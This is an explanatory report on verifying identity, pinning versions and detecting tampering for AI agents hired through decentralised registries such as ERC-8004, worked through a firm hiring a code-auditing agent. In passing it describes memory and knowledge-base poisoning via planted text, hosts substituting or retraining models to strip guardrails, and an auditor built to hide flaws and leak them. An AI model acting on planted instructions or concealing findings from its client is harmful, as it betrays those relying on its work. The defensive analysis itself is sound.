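# Tamper Resistance and Trust in Decentralised Marketplaces of AI Agents

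## What is sold in a decentralised agent marketplace and what can be altered

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to carry out tasks by calling other programs and taking actions such as sending a message or paying a bill. In a decentralised marketplace, anyone can list an agent for hire, and no central company inspects the agents, runs them or compensates clients for bad work. A public registry, often controlled by a program on a blockchain, holds the listings. Each agent runs on whatever machine its operator chooses.

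Decentralised agent marketplaces are new. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for registries of agent identity, client feedback and independent checks, went live on 29 January 2026. The updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), counts 530,266 agent registrations across 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. Registration is cheap and open to everyone, so the count is weak evidence of how many agents do real work.

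A client who hires an agent from a marketplace registry never takes possession of it. The agent's model, instructions, tools, memory or owner can change after it has received good reviews, while its registry entry looks the same. Tampering here means a change to a deployed agent (one that is running and taking work) that its client, or whoever has the right to approve changes, did not authorise.

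### A firm hires an auditor

Suppose a firm has written a program that will hold its customers' deposits on a blockchain. A mistake in the program can let a thief withdraw everything, and no bank can reverse the transfers. Before launch, the firm wants an audit, a search of the code for exploitable mistakes. It finds a code-auditing agent in a public registry, with good ratings and a low price, but has never dealt with the people behind the agent.

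The low price is plausible. Shen and colleagues report that GPTScan, an early tool that combines a language model with conventional code analysis, needed about 14 seconds per 1,000 lines and cost one cent per scan. It also found nine vulnerabilities that human auditors had missed, and its precision on one class of programs was above 90%. Precision is the share of warnings that turn out to be real, so it does not measure how many vulnerabilities the tool misses, which are the greater danger to the firm.

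For this reason, a firm buying an audit needs to know how the agent works as well as what it returns. An agent that reads every line and finds no flaws returns much the same report as one that reads nothing. The firm also has to hand over unreleased code, and anyone who learns of a flaw before the firm does can wait for the launch and steal the deposits.

The listing involves several parties. The developer wrote the agent. The owner controls its registry entry and may update or sell it. The host controls the machine on which the agent or its model runs. There are often two hosts, because many agents run on a rented server and send each question to a model that another company operates. The client, here the firm, hires the agent. One person may fill several of these roles. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a human or an institution remains the legal principal, while the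 agent may depend on a model provider, a data provider and a wallet operator, each with its own suppliers.

A validator is an outside party that checks an agent's work, for instance by running the job again. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the agent's owner or operator requests the check and names the validator, so a client should ask who chose the validator. Shen and colleagues measured only the identity and feedback registries, which they describe as the two with activity on the blockchain, so validators seem to be rare so far.

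### How a job runs from discovery to payment

The registry and the payments rely on standard tools, including hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any part of the file changes. Two people who get the same hash can therefore conclude that they have the same file. A digital signature is a code that only someone with a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the message, but not that the message is true or that only its rightful owner has the key.

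Both devices depend on the underlying mathematics. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. It is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect the signature schemes of particular blockchains.

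A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in parallel, accepting a change only when they agree that it follows the rules. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that all those computers run in the same way. Smart contracts often manage tokens, which are entries recording that a certain account owns a certain item. Each agent's entry in an ERC-8004 registry is a token of this kind, and whoever holds it is the agent's owner. (In AI, "token" usually means a piece of text that a model processes, and the two senses have nothing to do with each other.)

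Other protocols carry the work itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how it hands work to another agent. x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, puts a payment inside an ordinary web request.

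A marketplace can combine these parts in different ways. One route for the firm's audit runs as follows:

1. The firm, or a purchasing agent acting for it, searches the registry and follows an entry to the registration file, a document that gives the agent's description and service addresses.
2. From the service address it fetches the agent card, a file that lists the agent's skills, how to reach it and how to log in. Version 1.0 of A2A, which came out in March 2026, added signed cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).
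3. The firm sends its code as a task. The agent's server answers with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
4. The firm's software signs a payment for that amount and repeats the request. The server checks the payment, either alone or through an outside payment service.
5. The agent does the job. It passes the code and its own instructions to the model, calls analysis tools, perhaps through MCP, and assembles a report. The task moves from "submitted" to "working" and then to an end state such as "completed" or "failed".
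6. The server settles the payment on the blockchain and delivers the report. The firm may then post a rating.

No step in this sequence tests the report. In the flow that Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes, payment settles before delivery, so the firm has paid before it can read anything. The agent's own server sets the state to "completed". A2A treats the remote agent as opaque by design, and Ghumare explains that a client does not get the agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

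The payments recorded so far are tiny. Shen and colleagues found 432,913 payments through one x402 settlement contract on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, up to 1 September 2026. The median payment was $0.0012 and the total was $130,171, much of it the same money passing between accounts on a single day. Monthly payments fell from 240,098 in March to 1,098 in August. The count is a lower bound because it omits other blockchains and payments that bypass the contract. At about a tenth of a cent per job, almost any check would cost more than the work. Checks make sense for jobs like the firm's audit, where large deposits are at stake even if the fee is small.

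### Why a blockchain protects the record and not the agent

The blockchain holds very little about each agent. Quicknode (2026), a company that runs an explorer for these registries, lists a number, the owner's account, a pointer to a file stored elsewhere, and some optional extra data. Nobody can rewrite these items unnoticed, because the altered record would not match thousands of other copies. This protection covers the pointer but not the registration file it leads to. That file gives the web address of a machine, which may in turn call a model on another machine. A host can replace everything from the web address onwards without touching the blockchain.

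Running the whole agent on the blockchain would close that gap in principle, but it is hardly practical. Every participating computer would have to repeat the model's calculations, which run to billions for each word. The firm's unreleased code would also be public, because blockchains do not keep data confidential on their own (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower role for blockchains, which would hold identities, permissions, task commitments and payment conditions in a form that strangers can verify. It states that a blockchain cannot determine whether a model's reasoning is correct or a tool call is safe.

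The word "trustless" overstates what these systems achieve. Advocates often use it to mean that a user need not rely on any single third party, but Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, concede in their own definition that the technique often just moves trust to code, hardware or governance. Shen and colleagues similarly conclude that an entry in an agent registry is durable evidence that someone created an identity, but no evidence that the agent behind it does anything.

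### What can change, and who can change it

The parts of a deployed agent differ considerably in who can access them. The model weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds. The system prompt is the instructions that precede every client's request. Ordinary code controls when the model is called and what happens to its answers. Tools are outside programs that the agent uses, and skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that it loads to gain an ability. Memory is what the agent keeps from earlier jobs. It uses its keys to sign payments and messages.

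Several of the checks below rely on remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a protected area of a machine has loaded.

| Part | Who can alter it | What the client would notice | What kind of check could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's host; a developer who retrains the model | Perhaps weaker or different answers; often nothing | Attestation or a mathematical proof covering the model; statistical tests of its answers |
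| System prompt | Owner, developer or host; an intruder on the machine | Usually nothing, since most prompts are secret | A hash of the approved prompt, with attestation that the agent loaded that text |
| Code | The developer, through an update; the host | New features or errors; nothing if the change is careful | Comparison of the approved version's hash with the attested one |
| Tools and skills | Their outside publishers; owner; host | Nothing until a tool returns something odd | Fixed versions and hashes; logs of tool calls. A remote tool can still change behind the same address |
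| Memory | The host; anyone whose text the agent stores, including other clients | Strange advice in a later job, perhaps only on one subject | A record of where each entry came from; a trial run with empty memory |
| Keys | The owner, who can replace them; a host or thief who copies them | Nothing, if a thief signs with the same key | Attestation that the key exists only inside protected hardware; alerts on unusual payments |
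| Owner | The owner, by selling the entry; a thief with the owner's key | A new account in the registry, if the client looks | The transfer history on the blockchain |

Only the last row covers something the blockchain itself records by default. The transfer history shows that an entry moved to another account, but if the entry stays in the same account, the history does not show who holds that account's key.

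Dishonest hosts may serve answers from a different model than the one they advertise, known as model substitution, because a cheaper model saves money on every request. They can also retrain the model, which is harder to notice. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a few hours of further training completely removed the safety guardrails of an openly downloadable model. An agent built on the retrained model could still be advertised under the original model's name.

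Memory and tools are exposed even to people who have no access to the machine. A language model receives its system prompt, the client's request and any outside text in one stream, and Zhu and colleagues explain that it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. They also describe experiments in which a few texts planted in a knowledge base led a model to give answers the attacker had chosen. Suppose an earlier client of the auditing agent submits code with a comment stating that a certain software library is safe and needs no review. If the agent stores the remark, it could skip that library in the firm's program months later, even though nobody has changed the agent's code, prompt or model.

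Operators seem to take too little care with their agents' keys. Newer kinds of blockchain account let an owner give an agent limited, revocable spending authority. Shen and colleagues collected 560 code repositories, and only two mentioned the standards for such accounts. They conclude that most agents pay from a plain key or from the operator's own wallet. Anyone who copies a plain key can spend whatever it controls and sign in the agent's name.

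### Unauthorised changes, unannounced changes and agents that were bad from the start

People use "tampering" loosely for three different situations, and the remedies differ.

A change is unauthorised when someone alters the agent without the right to do so. The host of the firm's auditor might swap in a cheaper model, or an intruder might edit the system prompt. Allen and colleagues write that it is "not uncommon" for organisations to claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, another. Computational integrity, the assurance that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input, rules this out.

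An agent's owner can make an authorised change without announcing it. ERC-8004 lets the owner, or an operator the owner appoints, update the registration file, and lets the owner transfer the entry to somebody else. The auditor's owner might switch to a new model because the old one became expensive. Even if the new model is better, the ratings the firm relied on still describe the previous version. If the firm's contract gave it a say over updates, an unannounced switch would count as tampering.

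A client cannot tell these two situations apart by comparing hashes alone. A mismatch shows that the file changed, but not whether the person who changed it had the right to. To determine that, the client needs the owner's signature on the new version and some reason to think that nobody has stolen the owner's key. The comparison itself also requires the hash of the version that reviewers rated.

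An agent can also be harmful from the start. The developer could write the auditor to leave the most valuable flaws out of its reports and send them to a private address. The integrity checks would all pass because the agent is exactly what its developer published. Every hash would match, the attestation would be genuine, and the owner would never have changed. An honest but incompetent auditor would pass the same checks. The text of ERC-8004 acknowledges that the standard "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious".

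Hu and colleagues warn that using protected hardware to shield an agent from outside interference may increase the harm when its decisions are flawed, especially if nobody kept a way to switch it off. The firm has to use other means against a bad agent. It can plant known mistakes in a sample program and see whether the auditor finds them, have someone read the agent's code, look for ratings from clients it has reason to believe, or restrict what the agent can see and where it can send data.

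Some agents combine fixed code with instructions that can change. A developer can publish harmless code that fetches its instructions from a web address each morning. The listed files never change, so a check of those files alone will still pass if the instructions become malicious. The firm therefore needs to know what the auditor agent loads while it works, as well as what its owner listed.

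## Establish which agent you are dealing with

Anyone can copy the auditing agent's name, picture and description into a new registry entry. Before the firm sends any code, it has to check that the entry it read, the web address it will contact and the software that answers there all belong to the same party. The checks below have a fixed order because each uses an address or key from an earlier one.

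### Resolve the registry entry

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the identifiers used in the deployed ERC-8004 Identity Registry. Each one names the blockchain, the address of the registry contract on it, and the agent's number, which the registry assigns in order of registration. For an agent on Ethereum, the identifier begins "eip155:1", where "eip155" stands for the family of Ethereum-compatible blockchains and 1 for Ethereum itself. The firm needs every part to resolve an entry, which means looking up the record behind its identifier. Quicknode points out that the registry has the same address on each blockchain it supports, so the identifiers for agent 22 on Ethereum and agent 22 on Base differ only in the chain number, and the two agents may be unrelated.

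The lookup gives the current holder of the ownership token, the pointer to the registration file and the agent's payment wallet. Quicknode warns that developers often confuse the owner with the wallet. The owner's account controls the entry and authorises the wallet, which the agent uses to sign and act. According to Pinata, a file-hosting company, the wallet starts out as the owner's own account. Changing it requires a signature from the new wallet, so an owner cannot attach a stranger's wallet to an agent. The registry clears the wallet when the entry is transferred, so a blank wallet is a sign of a sale.

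A successful lookup shows that the entry exists and which account controls it now. If the number is unknown or the pointer is empty, the firm can stop checking.

Client software written from an old draft of the standard may look for these items in the wrong place. The first draft, from August 2025, identified each agent by a web domain and an account, with no token. A later draft from Ethereum listed the wallet among the "endpoints" in the registration file. In the deployed version that Xiong and colleagues studied, the file's list is called "services" and the wallet is on the blockchain.

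### Fetch the registration file

The service addresses in the registration file may use A2A, MCP or the ordinary web. Only the owner or an appointed operator can set the pointer to the file, so whoever controls the entry chose the file. The next section covers whether that person has edited it since the reviews. The file may also list the agent's entries on other blockchains, but nobody verifies those links, so the firm would have to resolve each one separately.

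Most registered agents fail at this step. Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations made on three blockchains between the registry's launch and 13 May 2026, and fetched the associated files.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Pointer never set | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
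| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

The fourth row comes to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. That may overstate the number of working agents. The paper's abstract describes the endpoints as "live", but the test requires only that the file declare a service, and the declared address may be dead. The test also excludes working agents if the type label in their file doesn't exactly match the official one.

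An empty entry rarely fills up later. Among the Ethereum agents whose owners added a pointer after registration, 92% had one within a day.

The ownership figures also need care. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 entries, nearly half the total. Bulk registration like this may mean that a few operators are stockpiling identities, but some of the accounts involved belong to platforms that register agents for other people. One account associated with the platform Nookplot, on Base, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 entries, each to a different address. Ownership on BNB Smart Chain looks widely spread but may be more concentrated, because one operator can hold any number of wallets and two text templates account for 85.2% of the agents there that have a usable description.

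The firm's own search would turn up few candidates. Of the agents with usable descriptions, only 1.4% on Base, 0.2% on Ethereum and less than 0.1% on BNB Smart Chain offered security or risk services.

### Confirm that the service address belongs to the same party

An impostor can easily create an entry that points to the genuine auditor's registration file, or write its own file that lists the genuine auditor's web address. Either way, the false entry would lead the firm to the genuine auditor's service but be tied to the impostor's wallet.

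Links in the reverse direction expose both tricks. The registration file should name the entry it belongs to. SATI's developer documentation describes this as "the NFT links to the file, the file links back to the NFT", where the NFT is the ownership token. An impostor who borrows the genuine file cannot change the agent number inside it. For the web address, Pinata describes a second file, agent-registration.json, which the agent's operator places at a fixed location on the service's domain. The firm fetches this file and checks it for the same registry and agent number. Only someone who can publish on that domain could have put the file there. If the file is missing, the link is unproven, and if it gives a different number, it contradicts the link.

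Pinata adds that the second file is unnecessary when the registration file and the service share a domain. Skipping it is safe only if the firm has also checked the agent number inside the registration file, because anyone can point a new entry at a file on somebody else's domain.

The registry enforces none of this. A smart contract cannot fetch a web page without an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to a blockchain, so Ethereum's first draft left the comparison to users. One participant in Ethereum's discussion forum objected that a stranger could then register a domain first and block its real owner. Numbered entries removed that conflict, but the domain check is still optional, and a client that skips it gets no warning.

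Agents can also use a name from the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which maps readable names to blockchain accounts. *ENSIP-25* (premm.eth, raffy.eth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the name's owner add a text record identifying the agent's registry entry. This is the same reverse link stored in a different place, and it requires no new contracts (ENS, 2026).

Control of a domain is fairly modest evidence of an agent's identity. A participant in the Ethereum forum wrote that serving a signed card from a domain proves control of it "(kind-of)", and the qualification is fair, since an intruder on the web server could serve one too. If a platform hosts hundreds of agents under one domain, the check confirms the platform but may provide no evidence about the individual agent. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* proposes that outside verifiers publish risk scores. They would test whether the web address responds,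 whether its security certificate is valid and whether the wallet has past transactions, but a careful impostor would pass all of these tests.

### Have the agent sign a fresh challenge

So far the firm has only compared documents, which anyone who controls the web server can serve. Next, the firm tests whether the agent can use the wallet's key. It picks a random number and asks the agent to sign it, together with the registry identifier, the service's web address, the firm's name and the time. It then checks the signature against the wallet in the registry. A valid signature proves that whoever replied could use the wallet's key at that moment.

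The random number in the message prevents an impostor from replaying an old signature. The web address guards against relaying, in which an impostor forwards the challenge to the genuine agent and passes the answer back. The genuine agent would see an address that is not its own and should refuse to sign. It should also sign only messages in a fixed format, because a signature on arbitrary text might authorise a payment.

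A signature from the wrong account is a clear failure, but silence is harder to interpret because many honest services cannot answer. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of more than 1,900 MCP servers, 99.4% of which had no cryptographic identity check, message signing or replay protection. Sharif has an interest in the problem, since the same document proposes a remedy, and MCP servers provide tools more often than agents for hire. Still, a firm that insists on a signed answer should expect to lose most of its candidates.

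A correct answer can also reveal a weakness. The wallet is initially set to the owner's account. If the owner never changed it, the agent signs with the same key that can sell the entry, and a thief who breaks into the agent's machine gets the identity as well as the money. It is safer to use a separate wallet and store the owner's key elsewhere. The firm can check the registry to see whether the two accounts differ.

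Payment addresses are a poor way to identify an agent. Some jobs run through the Agent Commerce Protocol, an escrow system that holds the client's money until the work is finished. Xiong and colleagues found no overlap between the accounts it pays and the wallets that agents declare in the registry, so a mismatch between the two is normal and is not evidence of fraud.

A single signature identifies the agent only at the moment of signing. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists a companion standard, ERC-8128, for signing every web request with an Ethereum key. The firm could also ask the agent to sign the finished report together with a hash of the code it received, which would tie the report to the identity the firm checked.

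The signature does not show which copy of the agent answered. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that an operator can run the same model in many places at once, and that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying the identity to hardware. The signature also does not cover the model, as a developer complained in the Ethereum forum. The auditor's host could replace the model and the agent would still sign correctly.

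Because of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, identity systems of this kind should be able to move their agents to new signature schemes. If a scheme were broken, strangers could sign in an agent's name. The announced weaknesses do not show that anyone can forge a registered agent's signature today.

### Check credentials about the operator

A valid signature shows that the firm is dealing with the holder of a certain key, who may be anyone. Credentials can connect the key to a person or company. The usual design combines a decentralised identifier (DID) with a verifiable credential. The holder controls the DID without a central registrar, and it leads to a document with the holder's public keys and service addresses. A verifiable credential is a statement about the holder signed by another party, the issuer.

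GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind the Legal Entity Identifier for companies and other organisations, proposes an "Agent Mandate Credential". An agent could use it to show which organisation it belongs to and what authority that organisation has delegated to it. With this credential, the firm would know whom to sue if the auditor leaks the code.

The firm has to check that the issuer's signature is valid, that the credential has neither expired nor been withdrawn, and that it names the key that just signed the challenge. The last check is easy to forget, but without it an impostor could use a genuine credential copied from another agent. Sharif distinguishes attestation, which is only as reliable as the party making it, from evidence, which anyone can verify without trusting its author. A credential is an attestation, so its signature shows that the issuer made the statement, but the firm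 still has to decide whether the issuer did any checking first.

A plan announced on 4 March 2025 ran into this difficulty, at least on paper. SingularityNET, a decentralised AI organisation, and the identity company Privado ID called it the first decentralised trust registry for AI agents. DailyCoin's *SingularityNET and Privado ID Partner to Establish Decentralized AI Agent Trust Registry* (2025) carries the press release, which promised credentials covering an agent's models, creators and audit status. A pilot with an agent called AIRIS would come first, followed by a larger registry that validated "authenticity and safety" with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof can show that an auditor signed a claim that an agent is safe, but not that the agent is safe.

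The registry seems never to have opened in the promised form. Privado ID has since become Billions Network. In January 2026, Billions Network's *SingularityNET x Privado ID*, which carried a notice about legacy content, still described the partners as building the registry. Neither partner appears to have announced a launch or published results from the pilot. Billions has its own system for agents, but Billions Network's *Billions’ Know Your Agent* described it as available only to selected customers and partners, and did not mention SingularityNET. SingularityNET's alliance has also announced, without giving a date, that it will adopt identity tools from a different supplier, cheqd. The partners may have quietly delivered the registry under another name, but clients have no known registry to consult.

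### Other ways to identify an agent

ERC-8004 is one of several designs for agent identity. They differ mainly in who vouches for the agent.

| Design | What the client can verify | Who vouches | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 entry | Which account controls the entry; with the optional files, which domain | Nobody | Who operates the agent |
| DID with credentials | Control of a key; statements by issuers | Issuers that the client accepts | How carefully the issuer checked |
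| Signed A2A card | That the card has not changed since signing | The holder of the signing key | Who that holder is |
| NANDA AgentFacts | A signed pointer, signed claims and whether they are still in force | The index and the credential issuers | How carefully the issuers checked |
| Certificates and DNS | Control of a domain; in some designs, a public log of registrations | Certificate authorities and registries | Who is behind the domain, unless a certificate covers the organisation |

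Signed A2A cards are the lightest of these. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the signature protects only the card's integrity, and other protocols handle decisions about identity and permissions. If the firm gets the key for checking the signature from the same server as the card, an intruder on that server can replace both.

NANDA, a project centred at MIT, separates a small, stable index from the details that change. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes signed index records of at most 120 bytes, each pointing to a longer document called AgentFacts. That document is a verifiable credential, often valid for less than five minutes, and its issuer can revoke it in under a second. Quick revocation would be an advantage over an ERC-8004 entry, which stays in place after its operator becomes malicious. But the speeds are part of the design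 and have not been tested, and several of the paper's authors belong to the teams building NANDA and a rival directory, AGNTCY.

Certificate and DNS designs reuse the machinery behind secure websites. DNS, the domain name system, translates names into network addresses. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, would attach each agent's own identifier to the name of an approved registry, so that an agent at abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. The client chooses among three strengths of checking:

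- Basic checking verifies the certificates of the server and the agent over a connection in which both sides identify themselves.
- Enhanced checking also consults a public log, so that nobody can replace a certificate quietly.
- Advanced checking confirms through signed DNS records that the domain and the certificate's key belong together.

The prototype took 58 milliseconds on average to register an agent and 25 milliseconds to find one. These figures show that the design is fast enough for large markets, but they don't measure how well it keeps out impostors. The design also depends on a central root that approves registries and can revoke them.

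IETF's *ANS v2* (2026), a draft for an Agent Name Service, requires less of newcomers. A registration authority confirms that the newcomer controls a domain, issues certificates and records the event in a log. A certificate that names the organisation is optional but raises the agent's identity score. The draft also ties each agent's identity certificate to a particular version of the agent, which ERC-8004 does not do.

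### Open entry or verified operators

A marketplace designer must decide whether anyone may list an agent or only operators who have proved who they are. Open entry means no company or government can keep a developer out. It suits small developers, people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and jobs too small to cover the cost of an identity check. Verification gives power to whoever performs it, and there is no common system to adopt. Otsuka and colleagues found that current products issue agent identities in incompatible formats and under different authorities.

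The main argument for verifying operators is that an agent has no legal standing, so a client who suffers a loss needs a person or company to pursue. Otsuka and colleagues add that no jurisdiction has yet settled who is liable for what autonomous agents do, which makes it even more important to know who the operator is. Verification also makes it harder for an operator with terrible ratings to abandon its entry and create another, as it can in an open registry. Open registration also contributes to the large number of empty entries that Xiong and colleagues counted.

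Verifying an operator's name protects the firm only if the operator has assets or a reputation to lose. A registered company can be an empty shell, and a thief hoping to steal millions in deposits would pay to set one up.

Two systems take an intermediate approach. The MCP Registry, a central directory of tool servers that Singh and colleagues describe, requires publishers to log in through a GitHub account and, if they want a domain-based name, to prove that they control the domain. Billions lets a person link a private identity credential to an agent through a cryptographic challenge, without exposing personal data, according to The Grid's *Billions Network*. This keeps the operator's name out of public view, but a client would still need some way to learn it after a theft.

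An open registry in which clients set their own requirements is probably the most sensible arrangement. The firm could ignore every auditor without a credential from an issuer it recognises, while someone buying a one-line translation could accept any agent that answers. The credential matters most against an auditor that was dishonest from the start, because such an auditor would pass every other check in this section. ERC-8004 offers no guarantee about such agents and refers clients to ratings, outside validation and hardware attestation. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on any of the three blockchains' main networks up to May 2026.

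## Fix the listed version and decide who may change it

The firm now knows which party it is dealing with, but the auditor's good ratings may describe an older version of the agent. To check, the firm needs a record of exactly which files made up the agent when reviewers rated it. Developers "pin" a version by making such a record.

### List the parts and hash them

Pinning takes a few steps, most of which fall to the owner:

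1. The owner lists every part that affects the agent's behaviour, including the system prompt, code, model, tools, skills and settings.
2. The owner computes a hash of each file and writes it into the list, which becomes the version's manifest.
3. The owner signs the manifest and publishes it. The hash of the manifest itself identifies the whole version with one short code.
4. The client saves that code when it reads the reviews. Before each job, it fetches the current manifest, checks the signature and compares the codes.

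Some parts don't fit this scheme well. If another company runs the agent's model, the owner has no weights to hash and can record only the model's name and dated version. Memory changes with every job, so the manifest can fix only the memory's starting contents and the code that writes to it. Skills that the agent downloads while working need separate checks, which a later section covers.

A secret prompt is less of a problem, because the owner can publish its hash and keep the text private. A rival could still guess a short prompt and test each guess against the hash. To prevent this, the owner can hash the prompt together with a long random number and keep that number secret too.

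Suppose the auditor's prompt contains the line "Report every flaw that could let anyone withdraw deposits." Someone changes "anyone" to "a stranger", and the agent may now leave out flaws that only an insider could exploit. The firm would see something like this, with invented and shortened codes (a full SHA-256 hash, a common type, has 64 characters):

| Part | Version that reviewers rated | Version on offer today |
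|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4f1c… | b82e… |
| Code | 91d0… | 91d0… |
| Model weights | c37a… | c37a… |
| Tool list | 06be… | 06be… |
| Whole manifest | e5a9… | 2d74… |

The last row alone shows that the version has changed, and the rows above narrow the change to the prompt. The rows don't show how serious the change is, because correcting a spelling mistake would alter the hash just as completely. The firm can ask for both texts or, when it tests the auditor with planted mistakes, include a flaw that only an insider could exploit.

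If every row matches, the owner is still publishing the files that reviewers rated. But the host may be running something else, a problem the next section covers.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

A hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code that developers wrote. A build turns this source code into the file that a machine runs, and the manifest normally lists the hash of the built file. A dishonest developer could therefore show reviewers clean source code but publish a program built from different code.

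Reproducible builds let a reviewer check that the listed file was built from the source code they read. Two builds of the same source can produce different files, because the tools insert the time, a folder name or whichever library version is newest. If the developer removes these variations, anyone who builds the source with the same tools gets an identical file, so the reviewer can build the code and confirm that the result's hash matches the one in the manifest. This works for code but rarely for model weights, since few people could afford to repeat the training and a repeat would seldom produce exactly the same weights.

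Even with a reproducible build, an owner could validly sign one manifest for reviewers and a different one for the firm. A public append-only log makes this much harder, because anyone can read it and its operator cannot remove or alter old entries without detection.

Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash covers the whole log. To prove that a manifest is among a million entries, the operator needs only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The client combines them with the manifest's hash and checks that the result equals the published hash at the top. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's.

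If clients accept only logged versions, an owner cannot give one client a special version without leaving a public entry. Honest owners can also check the log for entries they never signed, which are a sign that someone has stolen their key. The log's operator could show different logs to different people, so clients need to compare the top hashes they receive. The log also accepts malicious versions, so a logged version is not necessarily safe.

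### Signed records in the AGNTCY directory

The AGNTCY directory combines several of these methods. *Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello and Polic, 2026), a draft from February 2026, describes each record as a package of small files covering the agent's description, skills and location, with a SHA-256 hash for each part. The record's identifier is also a hash, so any edit produces a new identifier. Records may carry readable labels such as "v2", but a label can move from one record to another, so the draft requires clients to fetch records by hash. Publishers can also link a record to its predecessor, which gives clients a version history.

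Publishers sign through a system called Sigstore. A publisher logs in with an account at a company such as GitHub, Google or Microsoft and receives a signing certificate that lasts only minutes, so there is no permanent key to steal. But someone who takes over a publisher's GitHub account can sign as that publisher.

A pinned record can still lead to an unpinned agent. The draft's example gives the agent's location as "ghcr.io/agntcy/agent:latest", and publishers usually move the "latest" label to each new build. After such a move, clients would download a different program even though the record's hash and signature had not changed. Writing the program's hash into the address would prevent this.

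### Why the storage address matters

ERC-8004 entries have the same weakness whenever the registration file sits outside the blockchain. How much protection the file gets depends on the kind of address:

- An "https" address leads to an ordinary web server. The owner, or an intruder on the server, can replace the file while the pointer stays the same. Nobody can prove the change later without a copy of the old file.
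- An "ipfs" address leads to the InterPlanetary File System, a file-sharing network that derives each address from the file's contents. An edited file gets a new address, so the owner has to update the pointer, and the blockchain records the update.
- A "data" address contains the whole file. Every edit is a blockchain transaction, and the old text remains readable.

Xiong and colleagues found that 81% of agents on BNB Smart Chain keep their file inline in a data address, compared with about 29% on both Ethereum and Base. On Base, another 27% use https and 5% use IPFS. Base is the only chain in the study that makes meaningful use of IPFS. Most of the remaining entries have no pointer. Among entries with a pointer, roughly 43% on Base lead to a web server where the file can change without notice, while almost nine in ten on BNB Smart Chain are inline. The high figure for BNB Smart Chain probably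 reflects mass registration from a few templates more than concern about versions.

Inline storage also leaves linked files unprotected. In ERC-8004's example file, the A2A entry points to an agent card on an ordinary web server, where the owner could edit it unnoticed. The standard has a field for the hash of a client's feedback file but none for the hash of the registration file. Owners can instead put the manifest's hash in the registry's optional data, where every change is recorded in a public event. Olas, one of the platforms compared later, appends a hash for each new version.

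The blockchain keeps the updates to each agent's pointer in order, and Xiong and colleagues replayed them to reconstruct the current pointers. RNWY, which publishes trust scores for agents, is therefore only partly right to object that nothing in ERC-8004 links a new IPFS address to the old one. Clients get no indication of why a pointer changed, so a corrected typo looks the same as a completely different agent. The old file may also have disappeared, because IPFS keeps a file available only while somebody stores it. Another proposal on Ethereum's standards site would avoid outside files by keeping all of an agent's metadata on the blockchain.

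### Four permitted ways to change an agent

An owner has good reasons to change an agent, such as fixing a fault or replacing a key that may have leaked. The firm therefore needs to know which changes the rules allow and what it would see when one happens. ERC-8004 requires only one of the limits in the last column, the new wallet's signature.

| Change | What the client can see | What could limit it |
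|---|---|---|
| New registration file or manifest | An update event; nothing if the owner edits a web file in place | Fresh review of the new version; ratings tied to a version |
| New wallet key | An event giving the new wallet address | The new wallet's signature; approval by several people on the owner's side |
| Sale of the ownership token | A transfer to another account and a blank wallet | A waiting period; ratings that show which owner earned them |
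| Upgrade of a smart contract | New program code behind the same contract address | Several signatures and a waiting period |

Reviewing an agent again after each update is the most direct safeguard, but it costs money every time, so a marketplace might require a new review only when the prompt, code or model changes. Outdated ratings are harder to deal with because the feedback records that Xiong and colleagues describe identify the agent and the client but have no field for the version. Reviewers could put the manifest's hash in one of the free-form tags. Until they do, the firm can ignore any rating older than the latest update, if the date of that update was recorded.

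The transfer record looks the same whether an owner sells the entry or moves it to a safer account, or a platform such as Nookplot hands it over. A transfer is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove a sale. The ratings stay with the agent's number after any transfer, so someone can buy a good reputation along with the token.

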